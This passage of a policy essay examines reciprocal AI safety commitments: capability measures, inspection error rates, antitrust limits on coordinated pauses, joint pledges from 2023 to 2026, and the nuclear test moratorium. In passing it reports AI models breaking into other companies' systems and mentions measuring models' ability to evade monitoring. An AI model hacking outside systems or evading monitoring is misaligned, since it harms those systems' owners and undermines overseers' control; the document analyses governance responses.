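To compare loss between companies, an outside body would have to test every model on the same text, which none of the developers had used in training. It would need to keep the text secret and replace it regularly. It should also measure loss per character, because models divide text into pieces of different sizes.

That would solve the problem of comparison but not the problem of later training, so developers would also need to test the finished models. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they also give the companies more to argue about. The companies would have to agree in advance on what happens when a model passes one limit and not another.

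A measure also has to work when companies have a reason to evade it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Their definition is meant to slow progress even if companies relabel their work, and to be simple enough that reasonable experts would usually classify an activity the same way. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work towards the limit than miss work that speeds up AI. This makes cheating harder, but it could also make a compliant company look as if it were cheating.

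Any measure would have to cover internal models, and embedded evaluators are the obvious people to apply it to them. Even then, perplexity could only show whether a rival had kept to a limit on the pace of development. Two companies with the same score could differ greatly in how well they guard their models against theft.

### Missed breaches and false alarms

Inspectors sometimes miss a breach, which lets the company that cheated keep its advantage, and sometimes report a breach that didn't happen. If the promise lapses whenever anyone breaks it, a single false alarm releases every company from it.

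Suppose five developers have made such a promise, and each has a 10 percent chance of breaking it in a given year. An inspector can accuse a developer on fairly weak evidence, insist on strong evidence, or respond to weak evidence by asking for a second inspection. The error rates below are invented. The last column uses the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, where a developer gains 2 points by cheating while its rival is careful.

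| Standard | Breaches caught | Honest companies accused | Accusations that are correct | Chance of a false alarm if all five are honest | Penalty needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 80% | 5% | 64% | 23% | 2.7 points |
| Strong evidence | 50% | 1% | 85% | 5% | 4.1 points |
| Weak evidence, confirmed by a second inspection | 64% | 0.25% | 97% | 1% | 3.1 points |

If companies punished each other on weak evidence, the promise would collapse by mistake about once every four or five years even if nobody cheated. Requiring strong evidence prevents most of these collapses but leaves half of all breaches unpunished. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because honest companies are sometimes penalized too. Under the weak-evidence standard, cheating raises the chance of a penalty by 75 points, from 5 to 80 percent, so the penalty must be at least 2/0.75, or about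 2.7, to offset a gain of 2 from cheating.

A second inspection catches more breaches and accuses fewer honest companies than demanding stronger evidence does. But it takes time, and a company that is cheating keeps its advantage in the meantime. The figures also hold only if the second team doesn't repeat the first team's mistakes, which it might easily do if both teams depend on the same company records.

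A high standard of proof can weaken or strengthen a commitment, depending on what the developer has to prove. Anthropic's duty to match careful rivals requires "strong evidence" of their care, and its duty to hold back when it is in the lead requires "clear evidence" of that lead. The higher these standards are, the less often the duties apply. The possibility that a rival has a powerful internal model could be enough to prevent the second duty from applying. Under OpenAI's adjustment clause, a higher standard makes it harder for OpenAI to relax its own requirements, because it must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed.

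Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its rival is careful, and takes "strong evidence" to mean 90 percent confidence. A clause that requires a safeguard only if there is strong evidence that the rival is careful would not apply, so the developer could go without the safeguard. A clause that waives the safeguard only if there is strong evidence that the rival is not careful would not apply either, so under that clause the developer would have to keep it. The two clauses give opposite results whenever the developer's confidence that its rival is careful is between 10 and 90 percent. Most judgements about competitors' unreleased models probably fall in that range at present.

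The wording of a commitment also affects how hard a developer looks for evidence about its rivals. A company that takes on extra duties only after finding strong evidence that its rivals are careful has little reason to look for it, while one that can escape its duties by proving a rival careless may look too eagerly. In either case, the company would do better to leave the judgement to an outsider. METR has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and could perhaps judge for both, but each company would have to let METR tell the other what it found.

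## Can competing developers lawfully agree?

If METR told Anthropic and OpenAI what it had found at each company, and the two then agreed to slow down together, they might make the public safer and still break competition (antitrust) law. Even with good motives, rivals harm customers when they agree to release products later or hold back improvements, much as they do when they agree on prices.

### The two American tests

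Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". US courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products.

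Courts sometimes apply the gentler test, the rule of reason, even to a limit on output. In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that such limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it used the rule of reason because sports teams can't compete without agreeing on some rules. AI developers can easily sell models without agreeing on anything, so they might do better with another argument. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* argues from the same case that courts may avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with an arrangement.

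### Can safety justify a restraint?

The leading case, National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), is discouraging. An association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and an industry couldn't ask judges to decide otherwise. Developers who say that racing makes them careless are making nearly the same argument.

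Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't the companies' customers. That may not help much, since the rule of reason weighs benefits to *competition*, and protecting those people is hard to describe as one. Developers could argue that a safeguard makes the product better for customers, which is plausible for a security standard but less convincing for a pause.

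### The European rule

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. If an agreement is by nature harmful to competition, the European Commission doesn't have to prove its effects. But companies can still try to justify any agreement, which they can't do under the American per se rule. To do so, they must show that it promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition remains.

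The Commission has punished companies for agreeing to limit quality. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers would be in a much better position if their common standard were a minimum that each could exceed. A limit on the speed of development is harder to defend, because it caps something customers want.

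### From separate promises to a signed pause

Legal risk depends heavily on the design.

| Design | What a court would probably notice | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Similar promises that each developer makes alone | There is no agreement | Low |
| A competitor clause that reacts to public facts | Each developer decides alone, though the clause may look like an offer | Low, but higher if rivals reply |
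| Shared standards through an industry body | Members agree, but can still compete and exceed the standard | Moderate; usually the rule of reason |
| Exchange of sensitive information | Incident reports help safety, while release dates and prices help collusion | Low to high, depending on the content |
| A mutual auditor whose findings stop every developer | One company's failure limits its rivals' output | High, with an arguable defence |
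| A signed agreement to pause | The text proves both the agreement and the limit on output | Highest |
| A pause that a law requires | The government made the decision | Little or none |

A developer that watches its rivals and responds takes fairly little legal risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that courts have declined to treat such tacit coordination as a violation, citing Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007). The strategy described earlier, staying careful until a rival is careless, therefore requires no unlawful agreement if each firm adopts it independently. Anthropic's and OpenAI's competitor clauses are also part of each company's own policy. OpenAI's charter is riskier because it promises both to "stop competing" with a rival and to assist it. OpenAI could stop competing unilaterally, but assisting the rival would presumably require the rival's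 consent.

Announcing a conditional promise publicly can still cause legal trouble. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts. The FTC had accused Valassis of using a call with stock analysts to invite its only rival to stop competing on price. A developer that announces "we will slow down if they do" is likewise inviting its rivals to limit output, even if its reasons are very different.

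Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini are already making a similar argument in court. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they filed a proposed class action on September 18. They allege that the companies' agreement to slow down was formed largely on September 12, when the leaders of three rivals publicly supported Amodei's essay. They also cite the employees' July petition as a sign that the coordination had begun earlier. They object to the companies using a private agreement to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself or asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

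Public support for an essay is weak evidence of a binding agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic each had their own reasons to delay work later in the autumn. But even if the claim fails, the companies will have to spend money defending themselves, and chief executives will have a reason to keep quiet the next time a rival proposes restraint.

### Why a binding assurance contract is more exposed

The legal treatment of an assurance contract depends on what the signatories promise to do. If five developers promise to give an evaluator access to their models, a court would probably use the rule of reason, since all five could keep releasing products. If they promise to pause, the contract carries similar legal risk to the signed agreement at the risky end of the table. Making the contract conditional on enough signatures doesn't reduce that risk once the threshold is reached.

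Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective also help prove the case against it. A plaintiff normally has to find evidence of an agreement, and an assurance contract provides the names, terms, start date and penalties. The contract's membership threshold is a further problem. Until 2024, US agencies had guidelines that presumed some collaborations lawful if the members held no more than 20 percent of the market. A safety contract that required members with 80 percent of the industry's computing power would depend on the kind of dominance that worries regulators.

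An agreement meant to be binding might also be unenforceable. Courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so a developer that broke its promise to pause could argue in its defense that the promise was unlawful. The other signatories might then get no damages from that developer and still face lawsuits from customers.

Precise terms, inspections and penalties make a reciprocal commitment more credible, but they also make it legally riskier to sign. A loose public statement is fairly safe but gives rivals little reason to trust it. Developers might avoid some of the risk by making the safeguards binding and leaving each company free to decide its own pace of development.

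### What developers have asked for

Anthropic told a US government agency in 2024 that regulators should explain what safety coordination the law allows. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination on pacing are "legally challenging, and will require government support". According to Huamani, Amodei wanted the government to mediate or at least enable discussions between companies, and to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin.

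Altman's and Amodei's positions are closer than they look. Altman proposed that developers start by admitting evaluators and publishing their safety tests, which each can do without anyone's permission. Amodei's second step includes common limits on the rate of progress, which are much harder to agree lawfully without help.

### The reaction from governments

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened a joint inquiry into the subject on February 23, 2026. Several respondents asked the agencies to protect joint safety work by AI developers. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argued that the main question was whether coordination is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation, rather than whether competitors coordinate at all. That test would favour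 shared research but count against an agreement to pause development.

Some legislators were willing to go further. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress is not known to have enacted it. At a hearing in September, Senator Josh Hawley said that "there is no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption.

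The Trump administration has also been hostile. On September 15 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said, giving his personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Two days later another senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. At about the same time, the EU's top competition official argued that competition in AI reduces risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). By October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which described the exemption they wanted as broad.

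### Four ways to make agreement safer

The agencies could issue guidance on which safety projects they would judge by the rule of reason. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on how it would respond to a specific plan. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance or a review letter. One wrote that even guidance shouldn't let officials offset harm to competition with other social benefits. The engineers' case arguably rules out that trade-off.

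Federal guidance is the quickest remedy and the easiest to correct. It is incomplete because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general do not have to follow it, and a new administration can change it.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection. Courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects, and participants that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month for a service that is worth 5 percent less during a six-month delay. They would lose $120 million, and the companies would owe $360 million without the limit on damages. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products, so a pause would probably not qualify. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* suggests adding an exception for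 pauses that are transparent, limited in time, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

A separate draft bill from the Law Reform Institute copies an exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The bill would exempt exchanges of information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from frontier models. The agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The bill would clearly protect a warning about a dangerous model, but "assistance" may not cover a promise to stop building one.

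Government officials could host the talks, keep a record and prevent discussion of prices or customers, but their presence alone would not make an agreement lawful. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), the Supreme Court said that oil companies would not have been immune even if officials had known of and tacitly approved their price-fixing. Government support can also be short-lived. The FTC's investigation of AI companies over possible harm to consumers came a day after the White House accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

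One of the Chamber's experts thought a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* similarly argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. An independent organisation could set tests and publish results, while each developer decided for itself how to respond. An evaluator such as METR could tell rivals only whether a company had met the standard, without revealing its release plans. These precautions lower the legal risk but leave a developer free to ignore a bad result.

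### The moat objection

It is reasonable to be suspicious of these proposals, because a price-fixing cartel also solves a prisoner's dilemma. Each member does better by undercutting the others, so the members watch one another and punish cheats. A safety pact would use the same methods, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether its purpose is safety or limiting competition. A pause could let the leading companies spend less on new models while charging the same for old ones. They could also write safety standards that a small competitor can't afford to meet. One of the Chamber's experts recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

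A slowdown that binds only its members is an odd way to keep out competitors, though, because it gives everyone else time to catch up. The danger to competition is greater when the leading companies both get an exemption and help write rules that hold back newcomers. Ferguson distrusts that combination. Amodei wants something close to both, so he can't answer the objection by pointing to his motives.

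The terms of an agreement would be better evidence of its purpose. Developers could leave prices out of it, admit newcomers on equal terms, let members adopt stricter safeguards than it requires, and have an outsider decide when a pause ends. An antitrust exemption could require all of these terms and expire unless Congress renewed it. Those conditions would hinder a cartel, but companies that mainly wanted time for safety work should be able to accept them.

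## What became of joint AI safety pledges, 2023 to 2026

Developers have signed several joint safety pledges since 2023. Most are loose enough to carry little antitrust risk, and none set a penalty for breaking them. The table also includes two recent proposals that nobody has signed yet.

| Text | Who signed | What it asks of them | Do duties depend on rivals? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
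| White House commitments (July 2023) | 16 companies by July 2024 | Eight duties, from safety tests to labelling AI content | Not on whether rivals comply | No official body |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | A published safety framework, and a halt if risks stay too high | No | No official body |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | More than 1,100 employees | Nothing | No duties | Nothing to check |
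| Statements of September 12, 2026 | Heads of four developers, each separately | Nothing definite | Unclear | Nobody |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies | Four layers of controls | No | An auditor or evaluator for each company |
| OpenAI's shared limits (November 2026) | Nobody yet | Safeguards before passing each capability limit | Limits would need common agreement | Not specified |
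| Manchester Compact (planned for 2027) | Nobody yet | Human control, disclosure and independent checks | Not settled | Independent experts |

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share safety information with governments and one another, and protect the weights of unreleased models. Their other commitments included helping people recognise AI-made content and reporting publicly on what their models could do.

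A company's commitments still applied if another company broke its own, but rivals' progress affected which models they covered. The July version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4. A company that was behind could release a model about as powerful as GPT-4, with much the same dangers, without the commitments applying to it. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own best model, so the commitments also covered new models from companies that were catching up.

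The White House set up no way to monitor compliance with the voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed on 30 yes-or-no questions, using what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple had signed only about five months before the cutoff.

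The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, so the other five averaged a little over 50 percent. These figures probably understate what the companies were doing, because a zero meant only that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements secret. A few of the eleven also hardly develop models. Still, a rival reading the same public documents could not have judged any better who was complying.

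A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed anything. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without signing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on each commitment, perhaps six months after signing, partly to show what they did differently because of it.

The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but this did not undo the companies' promises. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the voluntary system he created in June 2026 for the government to review frontier models before release.

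### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, the same month as the first commitments, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, which is an industry body rather than a pledge. Meta and Amazon joined later. Its six members had the highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study, each at least 60 percent.

Membership may have made companies more careful, but other factors could also explain the members' higher scores. The members are large companies that can afford safety teams and detailed reports. Companies that signed the White House commitments early also scored higher, and all six members had signed in the first round. Some of the questions also asked whether a company took part in a forum for sharing information about risks, so membership probably raised its score directly.

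### Who kept the Seoul promise

The Seoul commitments were much more demanding. In May 2024 the UK government announced that sixteen companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, had agreed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. Each had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the promise to stop in extreme cases "a strong pre-commitment".

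The pledge was strong as written because it made no exception for careless rivals. But each company chose its own thresholds and could add exceptions when it wrote its framework. Google DeepMind added one in February 2025, a loosely worded clause about rivals. The joint promise could therefore turn into a set of separate policies, some of which had a competitor clause.

Companies were slow to publish frameworks, and only four had done so by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind in the month of the summit, so Magic, a smaller developer, was the only newcomer between the summit and September. The deadline seems to have helped. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with published or announced frameworks by November 2025, and more than half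 had announced theirs that year.

It is harder to say how many kept the promise on time, because a company could publish something by February and still omit what it had promised. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025) reported that month that The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had found that most of the original sixteen had not delivered everything they promised. The group named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them, even though Meta had just published a framework.

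By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had published nothing suitable: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices. The eight signatories without frameworks included all three Chinese signatories and five others, so the problem was hardly limited to Chinese companies. Excluding Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had frameworks, nine of the remaining seventeen signatories (53 percent) published one.

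### How good the frameworks were

The published frameworks were also weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent.

Those industries have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores are not surprising. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. This suggests a weak race to the top, since the better practices were already public and most companies had not adopted them. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20 percent and the best practices together would have earned 75 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving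 internal auditors.

The wording of these commitments matters most for whether anyone could catch a breach. Every company scored below 25 percent on specifying how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without defining them. Most also reserved discretion over major decisions, for instance by promising that they "may consider" a pause, which lets them consider one and carry on without breaking the promise.

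Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. They also found that some commitments had become weaker in later versions without a clear explanation. Unless companies publish a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from backsliding.

Anthropic gave reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026, but the new version is hard to reconcile with its promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below its thresholds. The new policy requires a delay only in some circumstances. Whether this breaks the promise depends on which risks Anthropic considers intolerable, and under the Seoul text that was Anthropic's decision.

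California is now the one place where developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks. Its Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A fine of that size would matter little to a company deciding whether to delay a frontier model, but the bad publicity might matter more.

### A petition and nine hours in September

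Employees launched *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, about a week after the Hugging Face hack became public. Its own count was 1,171 signatures, while press reports gave figures from 1,134 to more than 1,200. The signatories warned that automated research might speed up AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, so they wanted the US government's help with tools for slowing down.

The signatories of this pledge promised nothing, so they could not break it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause later, with a third party confirming that everybody was taking part, which is close to a reciprocal commitment.

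The heads of the companies went further on September 12. According to Berkowitz's timetable, Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m., adding that the details needed working through.

The four rivals could agree within nine hours because they didn't have to agree on much. None of the three replies set a speed, a date or a way of checking. The only firm commitment that day was Anthropic's unilateral promise to host outside evaluators. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and by November it had partly done so. Musk and Hassabis made no comparable promise in their replies.

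### The White House accord

Seventeen days later, Amodei and Musk sat at the same table as President Trump to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had been in the first group in 2023, were not among the six. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that the accord asks for:

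1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and after release, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that its models don't break into other systems.
2. **An internal check.** A team within the company tests whether those controls work and whether somebody has fixed the problems they reveal.
3. **An outside check.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
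4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who should monitor whom. The part about breaking into other systems responded to a real problem, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents. The accord does not limit how capable models can become or how fast companies can build them. It also creates no new legal duties, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

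According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that people inside OpenAI had warned about safety months before the hacks, and that the company's leaders had dismissed the warnings. The fourth layer seems meant for such cases, because it would take the warnings past the executives to the board. But OpenAI's board already had a committee overseeing the company's safety decisions. A committee helps only if somebody brings it the warning and it is willing to overrule the chief executive.

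The more serious gap for a reciprocal commitment is that each company's auditor reports to that company's own board. If Meta's auditor found that Meta's controls had failed, Google might not hear about it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and they could also use those meetings to exchange audit findings, within the limits of competition law.

Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility". Both readings fit the text, because it leaves open the possibility that the measures could become law. The evaluators who have since begun work at Anthropic and OpenAI could provide something like the third layer, but both companies had promised to admit evaluators before the accord.

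### Limits without numbers

On November 30, Altman and Brockman took up the shared limits Pachocki had proposed about a week earlier. They wanted developers to agree on how far AI should be allowed to exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Like Pachocki, they suggested perplexity as the measure, and they thought the first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

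Constantin points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers stayed below it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Leaving those questions open is reasonable in a first proposal, especially if rivals would have to help write it, but they are the hard parts. Two developers can sincerely endorse the idea even if one has in mind a limit that would stop its next model and the other a limit several years away.

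Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. OpenAI's commitment doesn't depend on what rivals do, but it is unclear what would count as breaking it, because people are likely to disagree about when they are losing control.

### The British plan for the G20

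The newest proposal comes from a government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that the British prime minister wanted to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global agreement. On November 30 he gave it a name, the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

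- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes like science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction, yet none of the four aims directly limits how fast that could happen. This may be deliberate. Amodei, whose September plan Huamani and Chan summarised, thought that rival governments would find it easiest to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, harder to agree on tests before release, and hardest to accept a speed limit on self-improvement. The British plan falls around the middle of that scale.

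The UK's AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. An agreement among governments could eventually cover companies that have ignored voluntary pledges, including Chinese companies. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. That looks difficult at present. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal alongside the announcement of the White House accord.

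### Did signing restrain anyone?

The Seoul pledge probably led several companies to publish frameworks that they would otherwise have written later or not at all. The number of frameworks rose from four to twelve in little more than a year, much of the growth came in the year of the deadline, and some of the companies had no obvious commercial reason to write one. Even if the frameworks were weak, publishing them mattered, because outsiders can criticise a written policy and legislators can require a company to follow it.

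There is much less evidence that a joint pledge has stopped a company from doing something it wanted to do. OpenAI paused in July 2026 after its models hacked other companies, but the framework that called for a pause predated the Seoul pledge. Anthropic announced its November delay as its own decision. The US government has restricted companies in ways that no joint pledge has. According to Nolan, export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

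Researchers and nonprofits were usually the ones who named the companies that lagged behind. METR listed the companies without frameworks, the Midas Project singled out three that had fallen short, and academics published scores for individual companies. Naming had mixed results. By December 2025, xAI was no longer on METR's list, but Mistral still was. xAI had other reasons to publish a framework, including California's approaching law, so criticism was probably not the only cause.

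Eight signatories failed to publish frameworks, and the other twelve left theirs in place. This is some evidence against the fear that one company's lapse releases all the others from their commitments, but it isn't a demanding test. Most of the eight were not close competitors of OpenAI or Anthropic, and a company gives up little by keeping a published framework that it can revise at will.

Anthropic's rewrite was a more serious test because it came from a leading developer and concerned a demanding promise. OpenAI nevertheless paused five months later. Developers could still be weakening their standards less visibly, since several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and some have become weaker without explanation. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is responding to a rival's lapse or has found its own promise inconvenient.

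The pledges also provide little evidence about whether reciprocity would work. In the three pledges that companies signed, each company's duties applied whether or not the others complied, so no company could punish a rival's lapse under the agreement or use it as a formal excuse. Frontier developers have not yet signed a pledge that binds each of them only while the others comply.

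## How reciprocal commitments have fared outside AI

Governments have made conditional promises about nuclear tests, battleships and greenhouse gases. Nine vaccine makers also signed a joint pledge while competing to develop vaccines, though their pledge didn't depend on what rivals did.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for nearly three years without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union had announced a halt first, at the end of March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests. It said it might test again if the United States went ahead with a series the Americans had already announced. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*, Eisenhower (1958) complained that the promise was in "bold headlines" and this condition "in small type". The Americans went ahead, and the Soviet Union was testing again by September.

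In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) offered in August to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from the start of negotiations "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". The United States would then renew the suspension a year at a time if an inspection system was working and wider arms control was making progress. The talks opened on October 31, and the Americans and British stopped testing. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* noted that they did so mainly on good faith, with no provision for inspection.

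The Soviet Union kept testing for a few more days, so Eisenhower's condition failed almost at once. On November 7, in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) said that the Soviet tests relieved the United States of any obligation. But he continued the suspension "for the time being" and warned that he would reconsider if the Soviet Union did not soon do the same. The last Soviet test had taken place on November 3, so the warning probably didn't cause the Soviet Union to stop. If Eisenhower had used his right to resume testing, the moratorium might have ended within its first two weeks.

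The American promise then weakened. In August 1959 Eisenhower extended it by only two months, over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, as Time reported. That December he let it expire. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) said that the United States was free to test but would announce any resumption in advance. The United States didn't test for the next 20 months, even though it had promised only to give notice.

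France never joined the moratorium on nuclear testing. It exploded its first bomb in the Sahara on February 13, 1960, and three more by April 1961. The Soviet government had promised in August 1959 not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, and France was a Western power allied to the United States and Britain. The Soviet Union protested but did not resume testing for another year and a half. When it announced new tests on August 31, 1961, it cited the French tests among its reasons.

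The delay suggests the French tests were more an excuse than a cause. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes pressure on Khrushchev from the Soviet military and a growing crisis over West Berlin. The talks on inspection had also stalled. In the United States, weapons laboratories and the Pentagon had pressed for tests throughout. In Britain, by contrast, Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* found great reluctance to resume and no strong lobbying from soldiers or atomic scientists.

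The threat of retaliation failed partly because retaliation was slow. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961. The United States tested underground within about two weeks, but not in the atmosphere until the following spring. By then the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested. The two countries carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962, compared with 231 in the atmosphere by all three nuclear powers from 1953 to 1958.

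The condition probably made it easier for each government to stop testing, because none had to accept a permanent disadvantage. There is less reason to think it kept them from resuming. Public fear of radioactive fallout gave each side a reason not to be the first to test again, which would explain why the Americans held back even when they were free to resume.

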